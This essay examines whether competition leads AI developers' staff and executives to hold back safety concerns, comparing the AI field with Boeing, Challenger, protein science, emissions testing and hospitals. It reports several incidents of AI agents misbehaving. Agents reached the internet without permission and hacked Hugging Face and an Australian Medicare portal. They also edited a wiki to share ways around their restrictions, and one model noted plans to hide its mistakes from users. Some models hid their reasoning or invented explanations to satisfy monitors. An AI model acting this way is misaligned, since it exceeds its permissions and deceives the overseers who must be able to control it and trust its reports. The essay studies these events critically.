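| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
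| June 27 | Staff on call traced a security alert to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. |
| July 5–7 | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, shut it down, told its maker about the flaw and resumed testing. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. |
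| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public. |

The public learned of the earlier warnings in August. OpenAI gave a first chronology at a security conference, and Willison (2026) wrote it up in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The full report followed later that month. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone highlighted OpenAI's admission in the report that an internal team had spotted agents on the internet in late May.

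Koch and colleagues object that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It did, but on these dates it went public one day after making the connection. The chronology is OpenAI's own, though outside researchers also examined the agents' behaviour. If this chronology is accurate, the attack itself is a poor example of a company withholding bad news.

The weeks before the attack are more troubling because people saw the warning signs and passed some of them on, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Pressure to keep the tests running may have influenced the June decision, but so may an honest mistake about how far the agents could get.

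### Incidents that outsiders revealed first

Two other cases fit the critics' account better. In late August, independent researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. The activity had begun in May. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters report from September 4, cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

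OpenAI then confirmed the incident and said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) like others it had already shared, not as a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives this distinction some support. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment, but a little-used wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. Even a report under the code would have gone to officials, not the public.

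The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and read files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, but it did not tell the Australian agency until September 10, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23.

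About 54 of those 96 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it sent the email, and another 13 before the public heard. OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the breach before finding it, and the Australian government was responsible for much of the last delay, since the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for the 29 days in between, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

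Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. In September, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, according to Mynavi News. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also reported incidents months after they happened.

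On September 16, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting future ones. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The company now intends to publish some cases before it has fully fixed the problem. Its senior safety staff still decide which cases to investigate further.

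These six reports are evidence against the claim that competition keeps companies silent. Nobody outside the company had found the incidents, and some were embarrassing, such as a model that wrote itself notes about hiding its mistakes from users. OpenAI also wrote that the industry had not solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". However, the reports came twelve days after outsiders exposed the wiki, when the company had good reason to think outsiders might find more. The reports were also not very prompt. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from May 25 to August 9, so the public waited five to sixteen weeks to learn of the incidents.

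### Launches held back and training paused

Developers sometimes accepted delays in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public about two months later. If a model sells well for roughly six months, that delay equals about a third of its best sales period.

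The company probably lost less than that by waiting. Its partners could use Mythos in the meantime, and R&D World reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help, which was good publicity. A company that leads its rivals in some ability also loses less by waiting than one that is behind, as in the Armstrong model.

The American government imposed or requested other delays. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, it barred foreigners from using the model because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. These cases provide little evidence about the companies' willingness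 to wait, but they show that a delay of a few weeks need not be ruinous. Anthropic's newest public model was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and the company still held the largest share offering on record that November.

On July 25, OpenAI also stopped all work on the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking and on models derived from it. In August it briefly paused some other training to add safety measures. OpenAI had never planned to sell the unreleased model, so stopping work on it meant losing research time but not revenue. NDTV notes that within weeks the company unveiled Astra, which is harder to monitor.

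### What investors have to be told

Companies have much less freedom to stay silent when they sell shares to the public. American securities law requires a prospectus to describe the important risks of the investment. If the prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact, buyers can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In the earlier example, a company that stayed silent about an incident lost only 10 because outsiders suspected so little. The risk of a lawsuit from thousands of shareholders increases the expected loss from silence.

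Competition can lead to more disclosure, because a developer that needs money to keep up has to tell investors things it might prefer not to tell customers. This helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus contained 93 pages of risks, including human extinction and the possibility that safety measures would slow the company down.

The duty protects investors, so it covers a danger to bystanders only if that danger could also cost shareholders money. A company can meet much of the duty with general warnings about what might happen, but such a warning can mislead if the event has already happened. In 2021 an American appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had kept repeating general warnings about privacy after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. A developer would risk a similar case if it warned investors that its agents could break into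 other companies' systems but left out that they already had.

Because OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, it has not yet had to publish its list of risks.

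## Why executives hold back too

An executive who worries about a new model has more power than Ana, because she can often order the delay herself. The fifth premise of the critics' argument is that she still holds back, under pressure from rivals and investors. Executives do seem to be aware of the danger. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

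### "Someone worse will lead"

Developers who carry on despite such fears usually give a moral reason. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that if this let the least cautious developers catch up, "it could leave everyone less safe". Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes the passage and calls the company's reasoning circular. It isn't quite that, but it does need four claims to be true:

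1. Rivals will not stop if we do.
2. We are safer than they are.
3. A lead can be turned into safety.
4. Our own speed does not make them go faster.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, came to doubt most of this and quit in the late summer of 2026. He writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

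Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is too pessimistic about whether its rivals would stop. In November OpenAI published figures on how fast its underlying models are improving, which developers normally guard closely, without any promise that others would do the same. He calls this an olive branch, though he concedes that OpenAI may prefer a measure of progress that suits its own position. Dario Amodei would reply that trust between two American companies isn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason for someone in a democracy to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to stay ahead of OpenAI.

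Several developers can each believe they are the safest, but at most one of them can be right. Zarkesh objects that Anthropic needs to believe it is safer than its rivals. The more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify their own speed, which gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors. The belief could still be true, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company and delaying its next large training run. But being safer than a rival may not be enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

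**Can a lead improve safety?** The most obvious way for a company to use its lead for safety is to wait while others catch up. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. A company that never takes that risk gets no safety from its lead in this way. The delayed training run suggests that Anthropic will now give up some of its lead.

Amodei mainly defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one developer shows that a careful practice is workable and others copy it. He denies that the strategy means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

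thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can do all this from second place. Amodei concedes as much in a footnote but says it works better from the front. Anthropic's own best example favours thezvi. The company published its first safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

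Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zarkesh thinks the effect is large. He believes Anthropic has pushed the frontier forward itself, helped Chinese developers who train on its models' answers, and pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The best reply is that these companies already had plenty of reasons to hurry.

An invented example shows why this last claim matters. Suppose that without a careful company in the race, a careless one would lead and the chance of disaster would be 30 percent. If the careful company led at the same pace, the chance would be 20 percent. But its entry makes everyone hurry, which adds 15 percentage points whoever leads. The chance is now 35 percent if the careful company stays in the lead and 45 percent if it falls behind the careless one.

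If the other developers would keep hurrying regardless, the company's executives can truthfully say at every meeting that falling behind would raise the risk by 10 points, even though the world would have been safer if they had never started. But if dropping back slowed the others enough to remove 10 of the 15 points, the chance of disaster would be 35 percent either way, and staying in front would not reduce it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so an executive can believe the convenient ones without being dishonest.

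### A quiet company without threats

At an ordinary company, a manager who hears about Ana's log weighs the danger against lost sales, and acts if the danger is big enough. If the company believes that a worse developer will take the lead if it slows down, the manager weighs the danger against that risk instead. Ana has tested her own company's model but not the rival's, so she can't show that a delay would do more good than harm. Her colleagues may discourage her without threatening her or getting angry, simply by believing that her well-meant argument helps the rival.

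Zarkesh says that people who joined Anthropic to do good find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and that they are surrounded by clever, well-meaning colleagues who share their biases. He adds in the letter that he did not realize how much his own reasoning was motivated until he left. While still at Anthropic, he compared its culture to a hive mind, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

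An employee in that state isn't silent as defined earlier, because her belief about rivals has already settled her concern and she has nothing to withhold. Anonymous hotlines can't pick up such concerns and surveys about fear won't count them, so if Zarkesh is right about his colleagues, both will make the problem look smaller than it is.

However, he is one person explaining his own change of mind. Anthropic's staff clearly do talk about the danger in general. Hubinger joined Marks in publicly backing Coxon's resignation statement, and both kept working at Anthropic. Marks said that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". The belief that someone worse will lead seems to keep developers from changing their schedules in response to concerns more than it keeps people from voicing them.

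### Competition in the written rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the main text, this commitment did not depend on what anyone else did, but under a footnote, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

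Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demand for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained is now mostly in the second part, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The July 2026 version keeps this division and explains it as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

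In its announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons that would have applied even to a company with no rivals. It wrote that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could build some of the strictest safeguards alone. The highest level of security against theft, for example, would probably need help from national security agencies.

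An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in three competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or that have doubled the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
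| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The company's table has no row for the situation that worries critics most, a close race against at least one careless rival. In that situation, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This closely resembles the Armstrong model, where a leader takes full care when the follower is far behind and less care when the follower is close.

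Anthropic may be close to the threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is nearly a doubling, although the policy has other conditions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

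The last condition still allows a large cut in safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of 100, a company at 90 whose rival released a system at 40 could drop to 41 and still meet it. The main limit is therefore the judgment about overall risk, which the company makes itself, just after a rival has launched. Still, OpenAI would have to admit publicly to lowering its safeguards, and an employee who objected could hold managers to a written test.

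Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member contrasted the new policy's flexibility with being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was when he sailed past the Sirens. But Odysseus wanted to be tied up because he knew the singing would overcome his judgment. A promise to pause is similarly most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic gave up much of its promise as those potential losses grew. The defence is that a promise nobody could keep would have been of little use anyway.

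### What executives owe investors

The law doesn't require executives at either company to put profit first. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would have a strong legal defense. But the law does little to require such caution, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, and the people a dangerous model might harm can't.

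Investors can't easily vote Anthropic's managers out either, since the founders hold the share that decides ordinary matters. But investors can sell their shares, which makes the next round of computing power more expensive and reduces the pay of employees who hold shares. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees were millionaires after the public offering. An executive who delays a release may therefore cost her colleagues money. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that Amodei promised after the offering not to yield to pressure from business or politicians.

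### What the board hears

A board can overrule a chief executive only on matters it knows about, and most of what it knows comes from the chief executive. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 reporting, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. No executive mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in the corridor afterwards.

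Other industries have had the same problem. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the shareholder, managers had received repeated reports of listeria, but the board's minutes did not record anyone telling the directors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting such dangers to them. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

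Anthropic has such a system on paper. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve a report on the company's risks every three to six months, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with criticism from staff. In most cases, the board learns of the reasoning after the decision. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. People who don't run the launch then review the "someone worse" argument, though managers still supply most of the facts about the rivals.

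Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a summary every quarter. Going ahead without adequate safeguards would have been a clear breach before the policy was revised in February 2026, but in a close race it may comply with the new version. An employee who thinks a release is reckless may therefore have no breach to report, and has to hope that the board reads her comments on the risk report.

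### The rift of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that researchers and managers at OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds over unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises what more than two dozen people told Axios. They said some internal models had hidden their reasoning or made up explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and testers had at times been unable to control them. Employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. Several said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

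This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry more, but both could be true. An executive may have feared AI for ten years and still not know what a model did in last week's tests, because four people summarised the results before they reached her. If so, part of the rift arises because executives, like the board above them, get their information secondhand.

The story is weaker evidence of a simple split between staff and management. Its two dozen unnamed sources are a tiny share of two companies with thousands of employees, and people who talk to a reporter are likely to be the unhappiest. The sources also disagreed, with some wanting to stop training new models while others thought the problems could be fixed. Neither group had kept quiet, since the sources described arguments inside both companies.

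OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the company had delayed training a recent model to strengthen security. If the delay was a response to staff concerns, some of those employees got at least part of what they wanted.

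### General warnings and specific ones

Executives have warned publicly about the danger. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and called for slower progress. What does an executive risk by giving such a warning?

In a race, what matters is losing ground to a rival, so a general warning that AI is dangerous does little harm to the company that gives it, while a warning about its own model can put it behind. Suppose two developers have 50 customers each. A general warning might scare off two from each, leaving them level at 48. If one announces that its new model switches off its logs, two of its customers may go to the other, and it trails by 48 to 52. The general warning may even help the company by suggesting that its product is very powerful.

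Amodei's essay fits this pattern up to a point. He spends a long paragraph on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but only briefly mentions similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. About ten days earlier, the Texas congressman Greg Casar had complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions about its own incidents. The question that mattered most to Casar (2026) was how often, in the past year, a model used inside the company had acted outside the container meant to hold it.

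But Anthropic itself had disclosed three of those incidents in July, including cases in which its models entered real companies' systems without permission, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Amodei also wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. General warnings can also harm the company that makes them. President Trump called talk of a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, and a company that depends on government goodwill can't ignore that. Coxon said that many executives speak more mildly to the press than they do in private, which suggests that they see a risk in alarming the public.

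## Whether competition is the cause

Nurses hesitate to correct surgeons and soldiers hesitate to correct officers, though neither group is competing to bring a product to market. The 40 employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed kept quiet in ordinary office jobs. So when someone at an AI developer stays silent, or speaks and loses the argument, that alone is not evidence that competition caused it. The question is how much competition adds to what would have happened anyway.

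### What else could explain it

The most obvious alternative explanation is the hierarchy between a tester and the board. If hierarchy is the main problem, a smaller share of warnings will reach the board when the chain of command is longer, and junior staff will speak up less than senior staff on the same team. These patterns will not change when a rival pulls ahead or falls behind.

Secrecy between teams could also keep staff silent, because it leaves them unsure whether a worry is new. If so, silence would be worst on the subjects a company guards most closely, and it would also occur at a government weapons laboratory with no commercial rival.

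AI developers have also grown very fast. Newcomers may not know whom to tell about a concern, and a reporting procedure that worked for 500 people may fail with 5,000. If growth is why concerns go unvoiced, the newest staff and the fastest-growing teams should be the least likely to speak up, and people should speak up more once hiring slows, even if competition remains intense.

Managers may instead hear every warning and sincerely think the risk is smaller than their staff do. If so, staff should rarely stay silent about their concerns. The disagreement should continue after the launch, when a delay is no longer at stake, and outsiders with nothing to gain should be divided in much the same way. The November rift at OpenAI and Anthropic seems to fit this explanation in part, since even the worried employees disagreed about whether to stop training new models.

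If competition discourages people from raising safety concerns, they should raise fewer when a rival is close, and the effect should be strongest for concerns that would take a long time to fix. There is no reason to expect either pattern from hierarchy, growth or honest disagreement. Secrecy might produce the first, because companies guard more information when a rival is close, but it wouldn't make people quieter about problems that take longer to fix.

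### Scientists who fear being scooped

Nobody has published a measurement of this kind from inside an AI developer, but economists have measured how competition affects how carefully people work in other fields. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams can't see how far along their rivals are. They all deposit their results in one public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of a team's work, regardless of the protein's importance.

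Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much each team feared a rival, so they predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract. They based these predictions on facts the scientists could have known before they started, such as how many papers others had already written about the protein. Among about 16,000 structures from university and industry laboratories, they then compared promising ones (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th percentile).

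Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other to finish the promising structures. They finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the drop from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

Harder proteins seem to explain little of the drop in quality on promising projects. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity, the estimated drop shrank by only about a tenth. Individual researchers also did poorer work on their promising projects than on their other ones.

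Structural genomics groups provide a stronger check on whether competition is the cause. They receive public money to map as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins. The quality of their work still fell as proteins became more promising, but by about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the other laboratories in the same analysis.

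Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two, about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider it conservative because the genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. By that estimate, competition caused about three-fifths of the drop in quality.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how much competition they expected on a project. Those who expected a lot said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. This resembles the cuts to safety testing at OpenAI. In protein science, later teams redid most of the poor structures, which Hill and Stein estimate cost billions of dollars. An AI developer can also fix a model after releasing it, but can't undo harm it has already caused.

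### Garages with a rival down the road

Competition can also affect what people report after they find a fault. Many American states license private garages to test cars for excessive emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, other people breathe most of the emissions, and garages hope drivers will come back for repairs. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 sites in New York State, where garages couldn't compete on the price of a test.

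Each additional competing test site within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate for cars by 0.07 percentage points. Because 93 percent of cars passed anyway, 7,000 out of 100,000 would normally fail. One more competitor let 70 of those 7,000 through, or 1 percent.

The pattern appeared only where garages had a reason to cheat and a way to do it. Sites that tested only an organisation's own fleet, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Nearby competitors made little difference to the results of cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate, or of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded most strongly to competition.

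Competition may matter more than an effect of one car in a hundred suggests. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue that nearly all the damage comes with the first rival, and that New York's garages already had plenty of rivals. They studied Chile, where about half of the local inspection markets had a single operator and the government decided when another could enter. Using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, they compared the same cars and the same firms before and after a competitor arrived.

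The existing firm's pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part of the inspection, it rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the firm rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The increase was largest in former monopolies. Pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20 percent, though the researchers found no effect on road accidents. When they used the New York method on Santiago, a city with many competing stations, they found almost no effect either.

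Comparing today's AI developers may not show whether competition discourages staff and executives from voicing safety concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had several close rivals for years, so one more competitor might make no visible difference, even if competition had already made people much less candid.

A garage's motive is different, however, because failing a car annoys the customer, while a tester who reports a dangerous model may save the customer trouble. The comparison with garages works best for harms that fall on other people, as when a model helps its user attack someone else.

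### When rivals improve care

In the 1990s, England's National Health Service made its hospitals compete, mainly on price, when buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, used differences in competition between places and over time to estimate the effect. More competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths among patients admitted with heart attacks. Hospitals seem to have reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, by letting less visible aspects of care get worse.

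In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. Hospitals now received a fixed payment for each diagnosis, so they couldn't win patients by charging less. Doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and a new website let people compare waiting times and book appointments. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes how Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (who had also worked on the earlier study) measured the result. They compared hospitals with many others nearby to hospitals with few, where the reform gave patients hardly any new choices.

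Patients began moving towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival rates. After the reform, heart-attack patients at the hospitals facing the most competition were 2.3 percentage points more likely to survive for 30 days than those at the hospitals facing the least. Deaths from all causes showed a similar gap, and the competing hospitals did not spend detectably more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate analysis of the same reform, also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster where there was more competition.

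People having a heart attack rarely compare hospitals, but choice may still have helped them if hospitals that had to attract other patients became better run in general. The association cites later research in which English hospitals facing more competition also had better management practices.

Rivals can make people more honest as well as more careful. Stock analysts tend to be too optimistic about the companies they cover, because of conflicts of interest. Hong and Kacperczyk's *Competition and Bias* used mergers between brokerage houses to see what happens when an analyst has fewer competitors. If both houses had an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm would often dismiss one of them, for reasons unrelated to the oil company. In the year after a merger, the remaining forecasts for such stocks became more optimistic. An analyst probably finds it harder to flatter a company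 when investors can compare her forecast with many others.

So whether competition makes organizations less careful depends largely on what customers can see and what they pay for. Since buyers can judge an AI model's abilities much better than its safety, AI developers are closer to the hospitals of the 1990s than to those after 2006. They resemble the analysts in one respect, since a rival can test a public model and expose its faults, but it can't test an unreleased one.

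### Boeing had a rival and NASA had a schedule

None of these studies recorded whether employees spoke up. Official disaster investigations record this in great detail, but only for organisations where something went terribly wrong.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors that congressional investigators identified, including production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Competition from Airbus falls mainly under production pressure.

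Competition may also have encouraged Boeing's concealment. CBS News reported that Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because regulators might then have required pilots to train in simulators. That could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. An airline that already flew 737s had less reason to switch to Airbus if its pilots needed little retraining. A monopolist would also have wanted to avoid the cost, but it wouldn't have risked losing the customer to a rival.

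Under American rules, certain Boeing employees check the company's work on behalf of the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of them said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure, according to The New Daily (2020). These figures are high for people whose job includes raising objections. However, they can't show how much of the pressure came from the rivalry with Airbus without a similar survey from before Airbus launched the A320neo, or from a part of Boeing with no close competitor.

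The clearest warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant near Seattle that assembled the 737 MAX. In June 2018 he told the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted, that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass procedures, and that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside. He recommended pausing the production line. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reproduces his emails.

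The programme head replied the next morning that quality came before the schedule. It took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. By his account, he said at the meeting that the military would stop in such a situation, and the programme head answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson retired in August, and the first crash happened that October.

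Pierson voiced his concern by proposing a delay, but he was overruled. He had not worked on MCAS and knew nothing of its flaws, so stopping the line would not by itself have fixed the software. According to a Seattle Times story that the committee's staff cite, managers told workers that a pause was impossible because it would affect suppliers, airline customers and the share price. They didn't mention Airbus, but by 2018 competition with Airbus took the form of delivery dates that Boeing had already promised.

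NASA had no such rival when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Congress wanted the shuttle's costs to be internationally competitive, and Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for satellite customers, but no competitor would have reached a goal first if NASA had waited for warmer weather. The pressure came from NASA's own plans. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that in 1985 the agency was projecting 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system.

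Engineers at Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. The company first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius). Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice over their engineers' objections. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers' own company overruled them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people who made the final decision knew about neither the original written advice nor the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted the commission's criticism of a management structure that let safety problems "bypass key shuttle managers". Hierarchy can explain this failure without any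 competition between companies.

Challenger therefore shows that a deadline can lead managers to reject warnings even without competition. It is also evidence against the idea that they do so because delay is expensive, since a short wait would have cost NASA little. Once an organisation has committed to a date, managers may try to keep to it for its own sake. An AI developer without rivals would still face deadlines from launch events, promises to customers and perhaps a stock market listing.

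Competition affects who can postpone a deadline. NASA's leaders could have planned fewer flights without giving up any shuttles, but Boeing couldn't have slowed down without disappointing airlines that could buy from a competitor. If AI developers' deadlines are mostly like NASA's, a determined chief executive could relax them alone. If they are mostly like Boeing's, she would also need her competitors or a government to act. Two disasters can't show which kind of deadline is more common, and there are no congressional investigations of postponed launches to compare them with.

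### The records that would settle it

A researcher could test the race explanation at an AI developer with a method based on the Chilean study. The company would log every safety concern with its date, seriousness, estimated time to fix and what managers did about it. The researcher would then compare the weeks before and after a rival releases a major model, since the company doesn't choose that date. If the race matters, then after the release staff should raise fewer concerns that would take long to fix, or managers should reject more of them. The number of quick-to-fix concerns, and the share that managers reject, should hardly change.

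Simply counting the concerns wouldn't be enough. The number could fall because staff were keeping quiet, because they had less time to test or because the model was safer. To tell these apart, the company could plant flaws in its test models without telling the testers, much as airports send fake weapons through their scanners. Here are some invented results:

| | Ordinary month | Month after a rival's launch |
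|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 20 | 20 |
| Flaws visible in the testers' own results | 16 | 12 |
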